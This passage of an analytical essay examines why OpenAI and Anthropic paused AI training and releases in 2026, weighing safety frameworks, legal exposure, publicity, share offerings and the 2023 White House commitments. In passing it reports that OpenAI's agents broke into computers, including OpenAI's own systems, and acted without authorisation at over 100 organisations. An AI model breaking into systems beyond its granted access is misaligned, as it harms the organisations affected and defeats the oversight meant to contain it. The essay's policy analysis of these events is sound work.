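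However, waiting for incidents is a poor substitute for thresholds. OpenAI could learn from agents that broke into computers, because people were able to contain the agents and repair the damage. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, the first incident might be catastrophic.

### Why the companies stopped

Much of what OpenAI did is consistent with a sincere concern for safety. It delayed its largest training run longer than its smaller ones, and gave safety research priority when it moved work into the more secure environments. But in July OpenAI was also at risk itself, because its agents had compromised its systems. In the earlier figures, a company that bore only a tenth of the harm might take too many risks. Here OpenAI bore much more of it, so self-interest and concern for the public favoured the same decision. The two could favour different decisions about a model whose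 main danger was that it might help a stranger build a weapon.

Fear of the law explains the reaction to incidents better than the reaction to Astra's threshold. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as violating a framework under California's law, and OpenAI keeps its legal duties in a separate document, so it may have had little to fear from reading the halt clause loosely. It had more to fear from break-ins, since any of the more than 100 organisations it has told about unauthorised activity by its agents might sue. California sued in November, after the stops in the table had begun, but a company's lawyers could have foreseen such a case in July.

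Public scrutiny was also growing. When OpenAI slowed Astra, members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office (2026). A company that paused mainly for show would presumably announce the pause quickly. OpenAI published its warning about Astra within a day, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration. But it gave no details of its two-week training pause until 18 August, after the pause had ended. In September, it announced the halt within about five days, as the Associated Press reported, but took 22 days to announce that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Publicity may have influenced what OpenAI announced and when, but it does not easily explain a pause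 that few outsiders knew about.

Planned share offerings could have pushed the companies toward caution or toward faster releases. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and the Business Times had reported in August that OpenAI was also heading for an offering. Investors dislike scandals and lawsuits, but also delays to a product that brings in revenue. An offering therefore raises both the gain from a release and the loss if the release goes badly. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is hard to explain as a way to please investors, unless they saw caution as a sign of good management.

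A pause can also help a company argue for rules that apply to everyone. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared limits for very advanced AI and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited its September halt as a decision made despite losses to competitors. The proposal partly supports Seip's remark that people in politics try to bind others, although OpenAI had already stopped its own work. The proposed limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew, and InfoCom notes that the company left open how they would be enforced.

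All these motives were present after the incidents, so we can't tell from the stops which mattered most. The finding of 7 August is the best evidence for telling them apart, because Astra had not attacked anyone and OpenAI could have kept its doubts private for longer. This suggests a real concern for safety, or at least some respect for the framework. But OpenAI made the finding less than three weeks after discovering that its agents had broken into its own systems, when everyone there had reason to be more careful than usual.

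### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting the weights of unreleased models, reporting on models' abilities and limitations, and funding research on risks to society, but none was a promise to stop.

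Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company scored 1 if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise. Leaks and press reports did not count, so a company that did the work without publishing evidence of it also scored 0.

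The 16 companies averaged 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83.3 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. They did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero on this measure, which implies that the other five averaged about 54 percent.

That result could mean that companies keep easy promises and neglect difficult ones. Protecting weights against theft takes money and makes it harder for a company's own researchers to do their jobs, whereas reporting a model's limitations takes little more than a few pages. But companies also have good reason to keep quiet about their security. Some signatories mostly do not develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them. Meta, which scored 0, was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, though it still had unreleased ones to protect. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much money or effort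 each promise required, and a fair test would need those figures as well as access to the companies' private records.

In the Astra case, OpenAI partly followed its most demanding clause, the one on halting development, but did not take the much easier step of updating its framework first. This does not fit the simple pattern of developers keeping easy commitments and breaking hard ones. Perhaps the update was easier to postpone because nothing had yet gone wrong.

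The scores also do not show whether the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI might have tested its models for dangers even without a White House agreement, because it wanted to know about the dangers itself. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that readers can judge whether the commitment made a difference. A similar report on pauses would help if it explained which work the company would have continued without its framework.

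### How much a short stop can show

Every stop with a known length lasted six weeks or less. Larkfield's figures show how little commitment a company needs to get through pauses like these. An eight-month pause (about 35 weeks) would lose it 100, or about 2.9 a week if the losses were even.

| Length of stop | What Larkfield loses | Would it pause if revision cost only 20? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days, like OpenAI's September halt | About 4 | Yes |
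| 27 days, from the Astra warning to its release | About 11 | Yes |
| 6 weeks, like Anthropic's pretraining delay | About 17 | Yes |
| 8 months | 100 | No |

A weak commitment, which costs 20 to revise, would hold for up to seven weeks. A strong one, which costs 150 to revise, would produce the same behaviour in the first three rows. The table probably overstates what the 2026 stops cost, since most covered only part of a company's work. But a delay of a few weeks can cost far more than average if a rival is about to release a similar model. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* warned in August that commercial pressure might cut the Astra pause short. OpenAI released the model within a month, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have waited longer without that pressure.

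The developers also chose when each completed stop ended. On 28 August and again on 1 October, OpenAI decided that its security was good enough. METR and the safety group Redwood Research, which had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, said in October that they had not verified the company's repairs. A developer that can end its own pause never has to stay paused when an outsider thinks the model is still unsafe and the company disagrees.

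GPT-6.1 Astra may be a longer test, since OpenAI gave up a planned release without a known date for a new one. But OpenAI could keep selling the previous version of Astra in the meantime. Larkfield's eight-month pause would be much harder to bear, because the company would have to hold back its best model and also stop training a better one.
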